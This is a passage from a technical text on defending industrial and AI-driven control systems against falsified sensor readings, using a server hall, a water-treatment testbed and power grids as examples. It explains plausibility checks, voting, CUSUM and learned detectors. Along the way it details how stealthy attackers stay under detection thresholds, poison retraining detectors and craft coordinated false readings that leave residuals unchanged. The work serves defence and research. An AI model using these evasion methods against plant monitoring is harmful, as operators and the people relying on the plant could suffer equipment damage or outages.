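An adversary would find it much harder to practise on a real plant than in simulation. Shereen and colleagues trained each of their adversaries on 80,000 simulated five-minute episodes, or about 278 days of grid operation. Nobody could experiment on a working grid for that long unnoticed, so an attacker would need an accurate model of it. If the controller retrains every day, like the one in the Trane trials, the attacker's copy of the policy would also go out of date. These obstacles matter most for attacks that rely on finely planned errors. To overheat the server hall, an attacker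 only needs to know that a lower reported load leads to warmer supply air.

Local controllers reduce only some of the dangers. A policy that moves a valve directly, as the hotel policy is meant to, can react badly to false readings within seconds or minutes. A policy that sends setpoints within a permitted range has less freedom, but the local controller still applies any setpoint it receives, including the harmful 19 °C in the server hall.

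A safety interlock with its own accurate sensor can stop the process before the hall reaches a dangerous temperature. The harm is then a shutdown instead of damaged equipment, though a data centre shutdown may be serious enough to satisfy an attacker. The interlock does not prevent harm that occurs without crossing its limit, such as months of wasted energy from an over-reported load.

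## Which checks expose an implausible reading?

A policy trained to tolerate false readings still bases its setpoint on the readings it receives. Plausibility checks test those readings before the policy uses them. The simplest checks look at a single sensor. Stronger ones compare its reading with other evidence, and their value depends on whether someone who falsified the reading could also have falsified that evidence.

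### Checks on a single sensor

A reading may be missing, or it may arrive as infinity or as NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Software can easily test for these cases, but a carelessly written range check can miss NaN. Any test of whether NaN is above or below a number is false, so a rule that rejects loads below 0 or above 150 kW lets NaN through. Writing the rule to accept only loads from 0 to 150 kW keeps it out.

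A single infinite value can do lasting damage in a controller that learns. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the power supply and clock of a chip that ran small learning programs. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value corrupted less than 4% of the table of learned values but made the total vehicle waiting time 148 times as long. The value came from a fault in the chip, but an infinite sensor reading that reached the learning step could cause similar trouble.

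A range check tests whether a value is physically possible. It would reject a reading of 500 kW from a hall wired for 150 kW, but it would pass a false report of 60 kW, which is the hall's ordinary evening load. Limits tied to the time of day would be tighter. If the hall never draws less than 80 kW on a weekday afternoon, a report of 60 kW at 3 pm is suspect, although the day could be a public holiday. In the reactor simulation by Cárdenas and colleagues, the false pressure reading sat at the very bottom of the sensor's scale, where a limit based on normal operation would have flagged it. An attacker who knew that limit could have chosen a less extreme value.

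A rate-of-change check flags a reading that changes faster than the physical process can. It works well for temperatures, because a hall full of equipment cannot cool by 5 K in a minute, but badly for the computing load, which can fall by 40 kW in seconds when a large job ends. The check also misses a false load reading that falls by 1 kW an hour, because any usable limit would allow that rate.

Frozen readings are suspect because real ones fluctuate. Software can count how many times in a row a value repeats, but a working thermometer that reports in steps of 0.5 K may repeat one value for hours if the hall's temperature is steady. The check also misses attackers who replay recorded sensor data, because the recording includes normal fluctuations.

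A timestamp exposes some replayed recordings if the sensor adds it when taking the reading, because last night's data then carry last night's date. If the database adds the timestamp when the reading arrives, a recording looks new.

A report of 60 kW with normal noise and a current timestamp passes every one of these checks.

### Duplicate sensors and voting

Suppose the hall has a second load meter. If one shows 60 kW and the other 100 kW, at least one is wrong, but the two readings alone do not show which. With three meters, the controller can use the median, or middle value. For readings of 60, 99 and 101 kW, the median is 99 kW, while the average is 87 kW. A single false value, however extreme, cannot push the median outside the range of the two true ones.

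A vote among three meters fails if two report the same false value. If two falsely show 60 kW and the third correctly shows 100 kW, the median is 60 kW, and a system that rejects outliers would discard the only true reading.

Voting among sensors suits accidental failures better than attacks. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, points out that defences against deliberate attacks cannot rely on sensors failing independently. If three meters write to the same database through the same account, an intruder who controls that account can falsify all three readings so that they agree.

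### The server hall's energy balance

Other instruments can supply the extra estimates of the load. With a supply temperature $s$ and a hall temperature $x$, the energy balance implies a load of

$$Q_T = G(x - s)$$

With supply air at 19 °C, the reported heat load of 60 kW should produce return air at 25 °C, but the measured 29 °C implies a load of 100 kW. An electricity meter on the hall's power supply gives a third estimate, because nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat.

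If someone also falsifies the hall temperature to show 25 °C, the balance implies 60 kW, which matches the false load. Only the electricity meter reading is still inconsistent with the falsified values.

| False readings | Reported load | Load implied by temperatures | Electricity meter | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Load | 60 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
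| Load and hall temperature | 60 kW | 60 kW | 100 kW | 60 kW |
| Load, hall temperature and electricity | 60 kW | 60 kW | 60 kW | 60 kW |

In the third row, the estimates still visibly disagree, but their median is wrong. One true estimate is enough to expose the falsification, but correcting it by majority requires more true estimates than false ones. An operator who knows that the electricity meter has its own wiring and no link to the database has good reason to trust its estimate over the other two, but a plain vote counts all three equally.

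Sensors are never exact, so the balance check needs a tolerance. Suppose each thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.3 K and the load meter by up to 2 kW. The thermometer errors can shift the implied load by 6 kW, so the two estimates may differ by up to 8 kW with nothing wrong. If the alarm sounds only above 8 kW, the reported load could be as much as 14 kW too low without triggering it, because thermometer errors might hide another 6 kW. That would warm the hall by 1.4 K, which is within its 2 K margin, so the falsifications the check misses are too small to cause overheating in this hall.

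The check also needs time, because the hall warms slowly. When the reported load drops from 100 to 60 kW, the supply air is at 15 °C and the hall at 25 °C whether the drop is true or false, so a mismatch at that moment does not show that the report is false. The controller then raises the supply air to 19 °C. The hall stays at 25 °C if the load really is 60 kW, but begins to warm if it is still 100 kW. In the second case, with a time constant of 30 minutes, the implied load exceeds the reported one by 8 kW after about 7 minutes.

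With accurate thermometers, a check every five minutes would raise the alarm at minute 10, when the hall is at 26.1 °C, and the hall would not pass 27 °C until minute 21. The electricity meter would have shown the contradiction immediately.

### How many corrupted sensors a plant can tolerate

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the limit for plants in which each sensor measures something different. Their model has $p$ sensors:

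$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + a_t$$

Here $x_t$ lists the plant's true conditions, the matrix $A$ describes how they change in one step, and $C$ describes how the sensors respond to them. The falsification $a_t$ can be any number for each sensor the adversary controls and is zero for the rest. The result is the same if the model also includes known commands to the equipment.

Suppose the adversary controls at most $q$ sensors, and nobody knows which. A calculation can always recover the true state from $T$ sets of readings if, and only if, every nonzero difference $z$ between two possible states satisfies

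$$\left|\,\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right| > 2q$$

The expression on the left counts the sensors that would register the difference. To see why it must exceed $2q$, suppose that only two sensors read differently in a hot hall than in a cool one, and that the adversary controls one of them. One sensor indicates hot and the other cool. These readings fit either a hot hall with the second sensor falsified or a cool hall with the first falsified, so no calculation can determine which is the case.

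It follows that the number of correctable sensors is always less than half of $p$. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach the highest possible value,

$$q_{\max} = \lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives one false sensor out of three, two out of five and 24 out of 50. The limit for three is the same as in a median vote, but the sensors no longer have to be duplicates, because the model relates their readings to each other.

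The theorem holds only if the engineer knows $A$ and $C$ exactly, the plant is linear, and the readings contain no noise. The set of false sensors must also stay the same throughout, which is reasonable if the adversary needs much longer to take over another sensor than the calculation takes. Under these conditions, the false values can have any size and pattern. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) covers the harder case of noisy measurements, where a small falsification can be mistaken for noise.

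"Almost all" means that a randomly chosen system has zero probability of being an exception. Plants are not chosen at random, so a real plant can still be an exception. For example, suppose two unconnected halls each have three sensors estimating the hall's load. The formula for six sensors allows two false ones. But if both are in the same hall, they outnumber the correct one and the other hall's sensors cannot help, so the true limit is one.

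Finding the limit for a particular plant can take a great deal of computing, because the direct method may have to examine every subset of the sensors, or about $10^{15}$ cases for 50 sensors. Recovering the state optimally is also hard in general, because it means finding the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors involved, but it may correct fewer false sensors.

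One of their results applies directly to a supervisory controller. Suppose a local controller has a secure wired connection to its sensors, while the supervisory layer receives the same readings over a network that an adversary can reach. Under certain conditions, engineers can choose the local controller's gains so that the supervisory layer can correct the maximum number of false readings, and they keep almost all their freedom to decide how the local loop behaves. However, the local controller must have access to the plant's full state, which a single valve controller usually doesn't have.

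### Physical balances at a water-treatment plant

Researchers have tried balance checks on real equipment at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore built for security research. It treats water in six stages. Its checks take the form of invariants, conditions that must hold whenever the plant is in a given state. For example, if the inlet valve is open, the inflow meter must show a flow. For each tank, an invariant follows from the conservation of water:

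$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,(u_{\text{in},k} - u_{\text{out},k})$$

The level $x$ changes with the difference between inflow and outflow, and $\alpha$ converts the flow into a change in level. The check predicts the level from the flow meters and raises an alarm if the average gap between predicted and reported levels exceeds a threshold. In one illustration, an attacker holds the level reading at 790 mm while the tank empties and a pump starts to run dry. The inlet is closed and water is leaving, so the level must be falling, and a constant reading is inconsistent with the flows.

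Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, tested their own set of invariants against attacks by independent teams, which received documents about the defences beforehand. At the first event, in 2016, the invariants detected 10 of 18 attacks. Six of the eight missed attacks, including one that blanked the operators' screen, did not disturb the process while the researchers were watching, so there was no physical imbalance to detect. Another missed attack involved a chemical dosing pump, and no invariant covered the water's chemistry.

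Adepu and Mathur then added more invariants and ran them in two places. At the 2017 event, the copy inside the plant's controllers detected 21 of 31 attacks, and the copy that read from the historian, the database of past readings, detected 24. The three extra attacks changed data in the historian itself, where the controllers could not detect the change. If an AI controller takes its inputs from such a database, a check inside the local controllers could pass while the AI controller receives different data.

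Neither copy detected the brief attacks that stopped sensor signals from reaching the controllers. The controllers kept using the last values they had received, and the invariants were checked against those same stored values. Adepu and Mathur expect that longer interruptions would have been detected. Checking the age of each value would be a more direct remedy.

These counts mix false readings with direct changes to valves, pumps and programs, so they are not a detection rate for falsified sensors. They are also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that invariants derived from the SWaT plant's design requirements raised no false alarms, either on recorded data or during experiments on the plant. They also detected both attacks tried on the plant, but this was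 a preliminary study and two attacks are very few.

Slow falsification is harder to detect. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) describes invariants that a program learned from a simulation of SWaT. When a false tank level jumped above its upper alarm mark, the program correctly classified about 99% of the data recorded during the attack. That dropped to 63% when the false level rose by 1 mm a second, and to 57% when it fell at the same rate. A slow change has little physical effect until the false level reaches a mark at which the controller switches a pump or valve. Detectors that add up small discrepancies over time suit this kind of attack better.

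Finding the invariants also takes an engineer's time for every plant. *INVARLLM* (2024) proposes using a language model to help extract them. It uses data from SWaT and WADI, a related water-distribution testbed with 123 sensors and actuators. The SWaT recording covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Seven days of normal data can hardly show how often a check would raise false alarms over a year of changing weather, maintenance and worn parts.

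### Readings that normally move together

Engineers can sometimes check a reading without equations, because many readings in a plant rise and fall together. *The Process Matters* (Krotofil, Larsen and Gollmann, 2015) treats the problem as one of data veracity, which means that a reading truthfully reflects what it measures. Krotofil describes in full one method of this kind, tested on a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements.

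The method sorts the sensors into groups whose readings normally move together. It then calculates how closely each reading follows the others in its group over successive periods, and uses entropy to measure how scattered the results are. The entropy is zero if all the readings respond in the same way, and rises if a false reading does not follow the rest.

In one test, the attacker opened a valve that lowered the reactor's pressure and replaced the pressure reading with a normal-looking one. Two other pressure readings fell while the false one did not. These three readings had a correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means they move in perfect step, and 45-minute periods were long enough to expose the false one. In another group of readings, with a correlation of about 0.85, the method did not clearly detect a false reading until Krotofil used overlapping 12-hour periods, which is too slow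 to protect a hall that overheats in 21 minutes.

The method also detected attacks on a whole group when the attacker generated each false reading separately, because those readings did not move together. But an attacker who copied one false pressure onto all three sensors would go undetected. Krotofil therefore recommends grouping sensors that take different kinds of measurement, sit in different places and use different wiring. Laboratory analyses of the product can be a further reference if they are secure.

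The tests assume that the attacker cannot coordinate several false readings in real time. This seems reasonable for malicious code inside one small sensor, but less so for an intruder in the plant's database, who could read and rewrite all the signals at once. The groups of readings that move together can also change. One flow reading moved with its group during one disturbance and independently during another. Krotofil removed that reading because it could have caused false alarms.

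### The five gates of the hotel system

The hotel cooling system of Ali and colleagues has a forecaster, a small neural network that predicts each unit's next temperature and learns from the result every five minutes. Five gates protect its weights, the numbers that it adjusts as it learns:

- The missing-reading gate deals with gaps. The system fills a missing input from the unit's usual pattern at that time of day over about three days.
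- The range gate keeps values within limits, and the system clips temperatures to a physical range for each type of unit.
- The tensor gate replaces any remaining non-finite value with zero.
- The learning gate blocks an update if the error or the proposed change is not a finite number, and caps the size of the signal that drives the change.
- The lifecycle gate guards the software around the model. For instance, the system refuses to start if a saved model has the wrong structure.

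With these gates in place, one corrupt reading can move each weight only by a fixed amount set by the learning rate, however large the error. Ali and colleagues label this argument as proposed rather than measured, but they did replay hotel data with three one-cycle spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C, and the forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles, with no lasting offset.

Checking that a reading is present, finite and within range protects the forecaster from wild values but doesn't detect plausible false ones. If a room is at 25 °C and its sensor reports 22 °C, the reading passes. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupt reading within the permitted range can shift the forecaster once, but their argument that it recovers assumes that genuine readings follow. A lasting offset can keep shifting the forecaster's weights over 288 cycles a day.

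The system passes the forecaster's latest error to the valve policy's software to indicate how much to trust the forecast. A sudden false offset in the sensor reading would make that error jump. But if the forecaster keeps learning, it may learn to predict the false value, and the error would then shrink even though the room stayed at 25 °C.

The gates do not protect the valve policy from the false temperature either. The policy receives the readings directly, so a reported 22 °C could immediately lead it to advise less cooling. If the system were controlling equipment, the policy's output limits would slow the valve's movement but would not show that the reading was false.

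### Authentication, trusted hardware and duplicate computation

Authentication is a narrower test than any of these checks. A valid digital signature shows that a message came from a device with the right key and that nobody has changed it since. If the signed message includes a time or sequence number, the receiver can also reject a replayed old message.

A signed value may still be wrong, as when someone heats the sensor with a hairdryer. *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation* points out that if someone submits false data to a secure infrastructure, "false data will be delivered securely". *Cyber-physical systems security* (Gollmann and Krotofil, 2016) concludes that a control system should check its inputs for veracity and that its algorithms should tolerate some hostile action. Where the system verifies the signature also matters, because if a gateway verifies it and then stores only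 the number in a database, anyone who can write to that database can still falsify the load.

Trusted hardware protects the check itself. Many processors have an isolated area whose memory ordinary programs cannot read or change. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts a controller's inputs and settings in this area, along with a test of whether its output fits the expected physical behaviour and the response if the test fails. The paper demonstrates the design on a controller for anti-lock brakes. An intruder who rewrote the ordinary control program could not switch off the test. This protection would help against attackers like those in the 2026 FBI advisory, who disabled alarm logic.

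Longari and colleagues leave the controller itself outside the protected area because a small piece of code is easier to verify, which they think matters especially for controllers based on machine learning. However, their design assumes that readings arriving over the network from external sensors are true. If the isolated test receives a load reading of 60 kW, it will accept 19 °C as the right setpoint, even if the reading is false.

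Running several copies of the controller has the same limitation. Slooff and colleagues took a majority vote among three copies of a learned table, which corrected corruption in any single copy but not an error in their shared input. The voting code was itself unprotected. If three copies of the server hall's controller all received 60 kW, they would all choose 19 °C.

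## How do detectors find slow or coordinated falsification?

Checks at a single moment can miss a load reading that drifts below the true load by 1 kW an hour, because they treat each small mismatch as noise and don't carry it over to the next check. A detector that adds up the mismatches over time can eventually raise an alarm about a small error that persists.

### Adding up small residuals

In the server hall, the residual $r_k$ is the thermometer's reading at sample $k$ minus the 25 °C that a model predicts from the reported load and the supply temperature. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

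$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_k > \tau$$

The total starts at zero. At each sample, the detector subtracts the allowance $\delta$, which engineers set slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation so that ordinary noise does not build up. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5 K, $\tau$ is 3 K, the detector takes a sample every five minutes, and noise and the time the hall takes to warm are negligible. If the meter under-reports the load by 6 kW, the hall sits 0.6 K above the prediction and every sample adds 0.1 K to the total. The total reaches 3 K at the 30th sample and passes it at the 31st, after about two and a half hours. The energy-balance check, with its tolerance of 8 kW, might never have caught this error.

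If the meter under-reports by only 4 kW, the residual of 0.4 K is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. However, the hall is only 0.4 K warmer than it should be, well within its 2 K margin.

The same arithmetic limits any attacker who wants to stay hidden for $n$ samples. The residuals cannot add up to more than $\tau + n\delta$ without an alarm, so their average cannot exceed

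$$\delta + \frac{\tau}{n}$$

In the server hall, that is 0.75 K over an hour and 0.51 K over a day. Prolonging the attack does not help the attacker much, because a longer attack has to be weaker.

The load reading that slips by 1 kW an hour would trigger an alarm after seven and a quarter hours, when the hall is about 0.7 K too warm. Without the detector, the error would keep growing to 40 kW.

The test works less well against a sudden error. If the meter abruptly under-reports by 40 kW and the hall warms with a time constant of 30 minutes, the total passes 3 K at minute 20, when the hall is at 26.9 °C and less than a minute from its limit. A plain alarm on any residual above 1 K would have sounded at minute 10, so it makes sense to run both.

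All these limits assume that the hall thermometer is accurate. If someone falsifies its reading to show 25 °C while the hall is at 29 °C, the residual is zero and the running total does not change.

### Choosing the threshold for a simulated reactor

Cárdenas and colleagues tried the cumulative-sum test on their simulated chemical reactor, which becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. They used a linear model of the plant to predict the readings. To set the allowances, they simulated 40 hours of normal operation ten thousand times and measured how far off the predictions usually were. The allowance for pressure was 4.1 kPa.

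Raising the threshold made false alarms fall exponentially, while detection delay grew only in proportion to the threshold. This favours a high threshold wherever the process is slow enough to tolerate the delay. The reactor took at least ten hours to become unsafe, so Cárdenas and colleagues could choose thresholds that raised no false alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs and still caught ordinary attacks within a couple of hours. When an attacker halved the pressure reading, for example, the alarm came after about 40 minutes. With no detector, the true pressure passed 3,000 kPa after about 13 hours.

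They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, the allowances, the thresholds and the commands. This attacker could keep the running total just below the alarm, and tried three ways of spending the error that the detector allowed:

- A surge attack spends most of it at once.
- A bias attack spreads it evenly over the whole attack.
- A geometric attack starts with tiny errors and saves the largest for the end.

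The detector inevitably missed these attacks, but the pressure stayed safe. The surge attack failed because the reactor had barely begun to respond when the total reached the threshold, and after that the attacker could add only very small errors. Geometric attacks raised the pressure most. Even an attacker who controlled all three sensors could not make the reactor unsafe in 20 attempts of 20 hours each.

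I wouldn't expect the same result from every plant. This reactor responds slowly, follows its linear model closely and has control loops that an expert designed to withstand faults. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that large control systems often lack such resilience.

### Measuring the harm that goes undetected

Detection rates are a poor measure of how well a detector handles attackers who adapt to it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem at SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment plant. One stage keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. If the pH falls below 5, the acid can damage membranes, pipes and sensors.

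The researchers sent the controller a falsely high pH reading, which kept the acid pump running. Both a plain threshold test and a cumulative-sum test caught this attack. When they tampered with the pump instead, only the cumulative-sum test raised an alarm. It also caught several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

An attacker who knows the detector can design a new attack for whatever threshold the engineer chooses, and the detection rate against that attacker is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure two other things:

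- how far an undetected attack can push the process per unit of time
- how long the detector runs, on average, between false alarms

Lowering the threshold reduces the possible harm but makes false alarms more frequent. One detector is better than another if it allows less harm at the same false alarm rate.

By this measure, the pH detector was not good enough. The attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model, and in a little over five minutes when it used the best nonlinear one. None of the models tested could prevent this given enough time. The thresholds used in these comparisons also produced a false alarm about every two minutes, which no operator would tolerate.

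The detector worked much better on a water tank, whose level follows a simple balance of inflow and outflow. The controller closes the inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker can cause an overflow by making the reading rise more slowly than the water until it is 0.3 m below the true level.

With a plain threshold test, undetected attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative-sum test prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes, which is still eight or nine a day from one tank. That rate was estimated from only eight hours of normal operation, so it is based on about three false alarms.

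Tests with memory also did better in two other settings, recorded traffic from a large US water utility and a simulated power grid. Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used tests without memory.

The choice of model mattered too. An autoregressive model predicts a reading from its own past values, so false readings that change slowly can gradually shift its predictions. In the grid simulation, models that also used the controller's commands reduced the possible harm roughly tenfold. At the water utility, predicting a signal with the help of a closely related one constrained the attacker more than using a single signal, as long as the attacker could falsify only one of the two.

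As in the battery simulation by Öhrström and colleagues, a grid controller with integral action eventually cancelled the effect of a false command but not that of a false reading. False readings are also easier to hide, because the attacker knows exactly which value the detector will accept, whereas a false command acts through a real process that other people and events can disturb.

### The burden of false alarms

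A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low. But suppose a plant has 200 sensors, and a detector tests each one every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

$$200 \times 288 \times 0.001 = 57.6$$

That is about 58 false alarms a day, or about 21,000 a year. If a technician needs ten minutes to investigate each one, a day's alarms take more than nine hours. A single real attack would be easy to miss among so many, and staff would probably stop investigating after repeatedly finding nothing wrong.

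Reducing this to one false alarm a week would require a rate of about 0.00025% per test. Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the time between false alarms because an operator can judge "one a week" directly, but would need to know the number of tests to interpret a percentage.

An engineer could require two alarms in a row from the same sensor. This would leave about one false alarm every 17 days if false alarms were independent, but they are not, because a hot afternoon or a worn pump can distort the residual for hours. The improvement would therefore be smaller. Modelling errors also affect the cumulative-sum test, which adds them up just as it does false readings.

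Thresholds could also vary with conditions. Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021), in *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a learned program that resets the threshold at every sample, with an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. This program trains against another that learns to produce stealthy attacks. They report that it outperformed a baseline on standard simulated systems. A drawback is that the threshold then depends on readings the attacker may control.

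### Detectors that learn what is normal

Writing a model for each of 200 sensors is a lot of work, so many researchers train a neural network on recordings of normal operation instead. A common type, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. Because it was trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct normal readings well and unfamiliar combinations badly.

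In the server hall, an autoencoder's training data would often include a load of 60 kW with supply air at 19 °C and a hall temperature of 25 °C. It would never include the same load and supply temperature with the hall at 29 °C, so the autoencoder should reconstruct that combination poorly. This method doesn't require an engineer to write down the energy balance. But if someone falsifies both the load and the hall temperature to match a quiet evening, the autoencoder should reconstruct them well.

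Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe the usual alarm rule. With $x_k$ for the list of readings and equipment states at sample $k$ and $\hat{x}_k$ for its reconstruction, the detector calculates

$$g = \min_{k \text{ in window}} \; \max_i \, |\hat{x}_{k,i} - x_{k,i}|$$

One detector finds the largest error among the signals at each sample, then takes the smallest of these values, $g$, over a window of perhaps ten samples. It raises an alarm only if $g$ exceeds a threshold, so the error must stay high for the whole window. This prevents many false alarms, but the detector can miss a falsification shorter than the window.

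Learned detectors can be hard to evade. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers struggled to cause much physical damage without alerting one. But the tests behind such findings often use fixed recordings from testbeds such as SWaT, and a recording cannot respond to a false reading. In a working plant, the controller would react, and its reaction might expose the attack or change its effect. The recorded attacks also did not take into account the detector being tested, so a high score does not show how well the detector would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

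A detector's score also depends on how testers count detections. If they credit it with catching a whole attack when it flags any one sample during the attack, a program that raises alarms at random on 1% of samples would "detect" a 500-sample attack more than 99% of the time. Testers who use this rule need to report the result for random alarms alongside the detector's score.

Normal operation also changes over time. Kravchik and colleagues point to a testbed whose behavior drifted enough between two recordings to make a detector trained on the older one useless. Operators therefore often retrain such detectors on recent readings, which leaves the detectors open to data poisoning.

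### Poisoning a detector that retrains

Suppose the server hall's detector retrains every night and treats the day's average residual as normal from then on. On the first day, an attacker makes the meter under-report the load by 4 kW. The residual is 0.4 K, below the allowance, so the detector raises no alarm. After retraining that night, it treats a hall 0.4 K warmer than the model predicts as normal. The next day the attacker can under-report by 8 kW, and the corrected residual is again 0.4 K.

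By the fifth day the meter is 20 kW wrong and the hall is at 27 °C. By the tenth it is 40 kW wrong and the hall is at 29 °C, and the detector has never raised an alarm. The thermometer is still accurate in this example, so an ordinary high-temperature alarm at 27 °C would catch the problem, though later than the detector would have without the poisoning.

Limiting the total correction would also help. If retraining could never shift the expected temperature by more than 0.5 K from the original model's prediction, the attacker could keep the hall at most about 1 K too warm. The engineers would have to review any larger shift themselves, including those caused by a clogged filter.

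Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated poisoning attacks on autoencoder detectors using artificial data, testbed recordings and a live simulation of a chemical plant. Their attacker can falsify readings from some sensors but cannot enter the control network, so the controller and the detector receive the same false values. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker must move in small steps. The attacker must also avoid distorting the detector so much that it flags normal operation.

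The attacker in these experiments knew the detector's design and settings, which is unlikely in practice, except perhaps for a state-backed group. Poisoning the detector, or teaching it something false, was harder in the live simulation than with recordings because the controller responded to the false readings and changed the process. An attacker has to account for that response at every step.

### Coordinated readings that leave the residual unchanged

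A residual test cannot detect some falsifications, whatever its threshold. The best-known example comes from power grids, where operators calculate the state of the network from many meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker who knows how the network is connected can alter a set of readings together without changing the residual.

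In the simplified linear model of a grid, the readings are

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ lists the unknown state of the grid, $z$ lists the meter readings, $e$ is measurement noise, and the matrix $H$ describes how each meter responds to the state. Software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch $z - H\hat{x}$ is too large. Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors $a$ to the readings, and that for some nonzero $c$,

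$$a = Hc$$

The best estimate then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the mismatch becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The false readings match what the meters would show if the grid were in a different state, so they agree with each other as well as the true readings did.

The server hall has the same weakness. Its state consists of the supply temperature $s$ and the load $Q$. With four instruments, the readings without noise are

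$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{supply thermometer} \\ \text{hall thermometer} \\ \text{load meter} \\ \text{electricity meter} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ Q \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows two coordinated falsifications that hide a hall at 29 °C.

| Instrument | True value | Imitating a quiet evening | Shifting both thermometers |
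|---|---|---|---|
| Supply thermometer | 19 °C | 19 °C | 15 °C |
| Hall thermometer | 29 °C | 25 °C | 25 °C |
| Load meter | 100 kW | 60 kW | 100 kW |
| Electricity meter | 100 kW | 60 kW | 100 kW |

The quiet-evening version, $c = (0, -40)$, requires three false readings, while shifting both thermometers, $c = (-4, 0)$, requires only two. In the second case, the AI controller receives the true load and correctly sets the supply-air setpoint to 15 °C, but the local controller lets the air warm to 19 °C because its thermometer reads 4 K low. An attacker may not need to break into the database to do this. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, radio interference shifted two thermocouples in a metal chamber in a similar way.

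Protecting the electricity meter would stop an attacker from imitating a quiet evening but not from shifting the thermometer readings. Protecting the load meter as well would not help, since neither meter measures temperature. Stopping both attacks requires protecting either one thermometer and one load reading or two thermometers. Each of these combinations determines both $s$ and $Q$, so an attacker cannot change the estimated state without contradicting a reading known to be true.

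In the linear model, no hidden falsification remains when the protected meters are enough to determine the whole state by themselves. This means that $H_P c = 0$ only for $c = 0$, where $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) calls such a group a set of basic measurements and shows that protecting such a set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. The paper also considers checking some state variables independently.

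A grid with hundreds of state variables would need at least that many protected measurements, which is expensive. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast methods for choosing which measurements to protect first and where to install secure phasor measurement units, which measure the grid's voltages directly. These methods helped in simulations on standard test grids, but partial protection still leaves some coordinated falsifications possible.

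In a longer version of their work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) show that an attack can have more impact if it also uses the measurement error that operators normally tolerate. They also note that the attacker needs an accurate $H$ and access to every meter where $Hc$ is not zero, and that real grids follow the linear model only approximately.

Falsified readings that are consistent at one moment may become inconsistent later. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used the connection between two stages of a water-treatment system to detect carefully designed attacks on the earlier stage at the later one. To evade such a detector, an attacker must keep the falsified readings consistent as the water moves through the plant. Someone who controls every relevant sensor and knows the process well enough can still do this, unless the controller adds test signals that the attacker does not expect.

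### Testing readings against learned values

The detectors described so far all need a model of the plant or a record of normal readings. A reinforcement-learning controller may have neither, but it has learned how much reward to expect. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) bases a detector on those expectations.

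In one attack model, the adversary sits between the controller and the plant. It first learns how the plant behaves by watching it, then takes over the plant and sends the controller readings from an imitation. No test of the readings could expose a perfect imitation, so the detector looks for places where the imitation differs from the real plant.

The controller has learned a function $\hat{Q}(x, u)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. ($Q$ is the standard symbol and has nothing to do with the hall's load.) Write $\hat{V}(x')$ for the highest value of $\hat{Q}$ available in the next state $x'$, $R$ for the reward it observes, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor on later rewards. After each step, the detector calculates

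$$d = \hat{Q}(x, u) - R - \gamma \hat{V}(x')$$

The Bellman equation, a basic result in reinforcement learning, implies that $d$ should average zero if the learned values are correct and the readings come from the real plant. $d$ varies from step to step because rewards and transitions are partly random. The detector therefore averages $d$ separately for each state-action pair, ignores pairs with too few samples, and compares the largest average with a limit.

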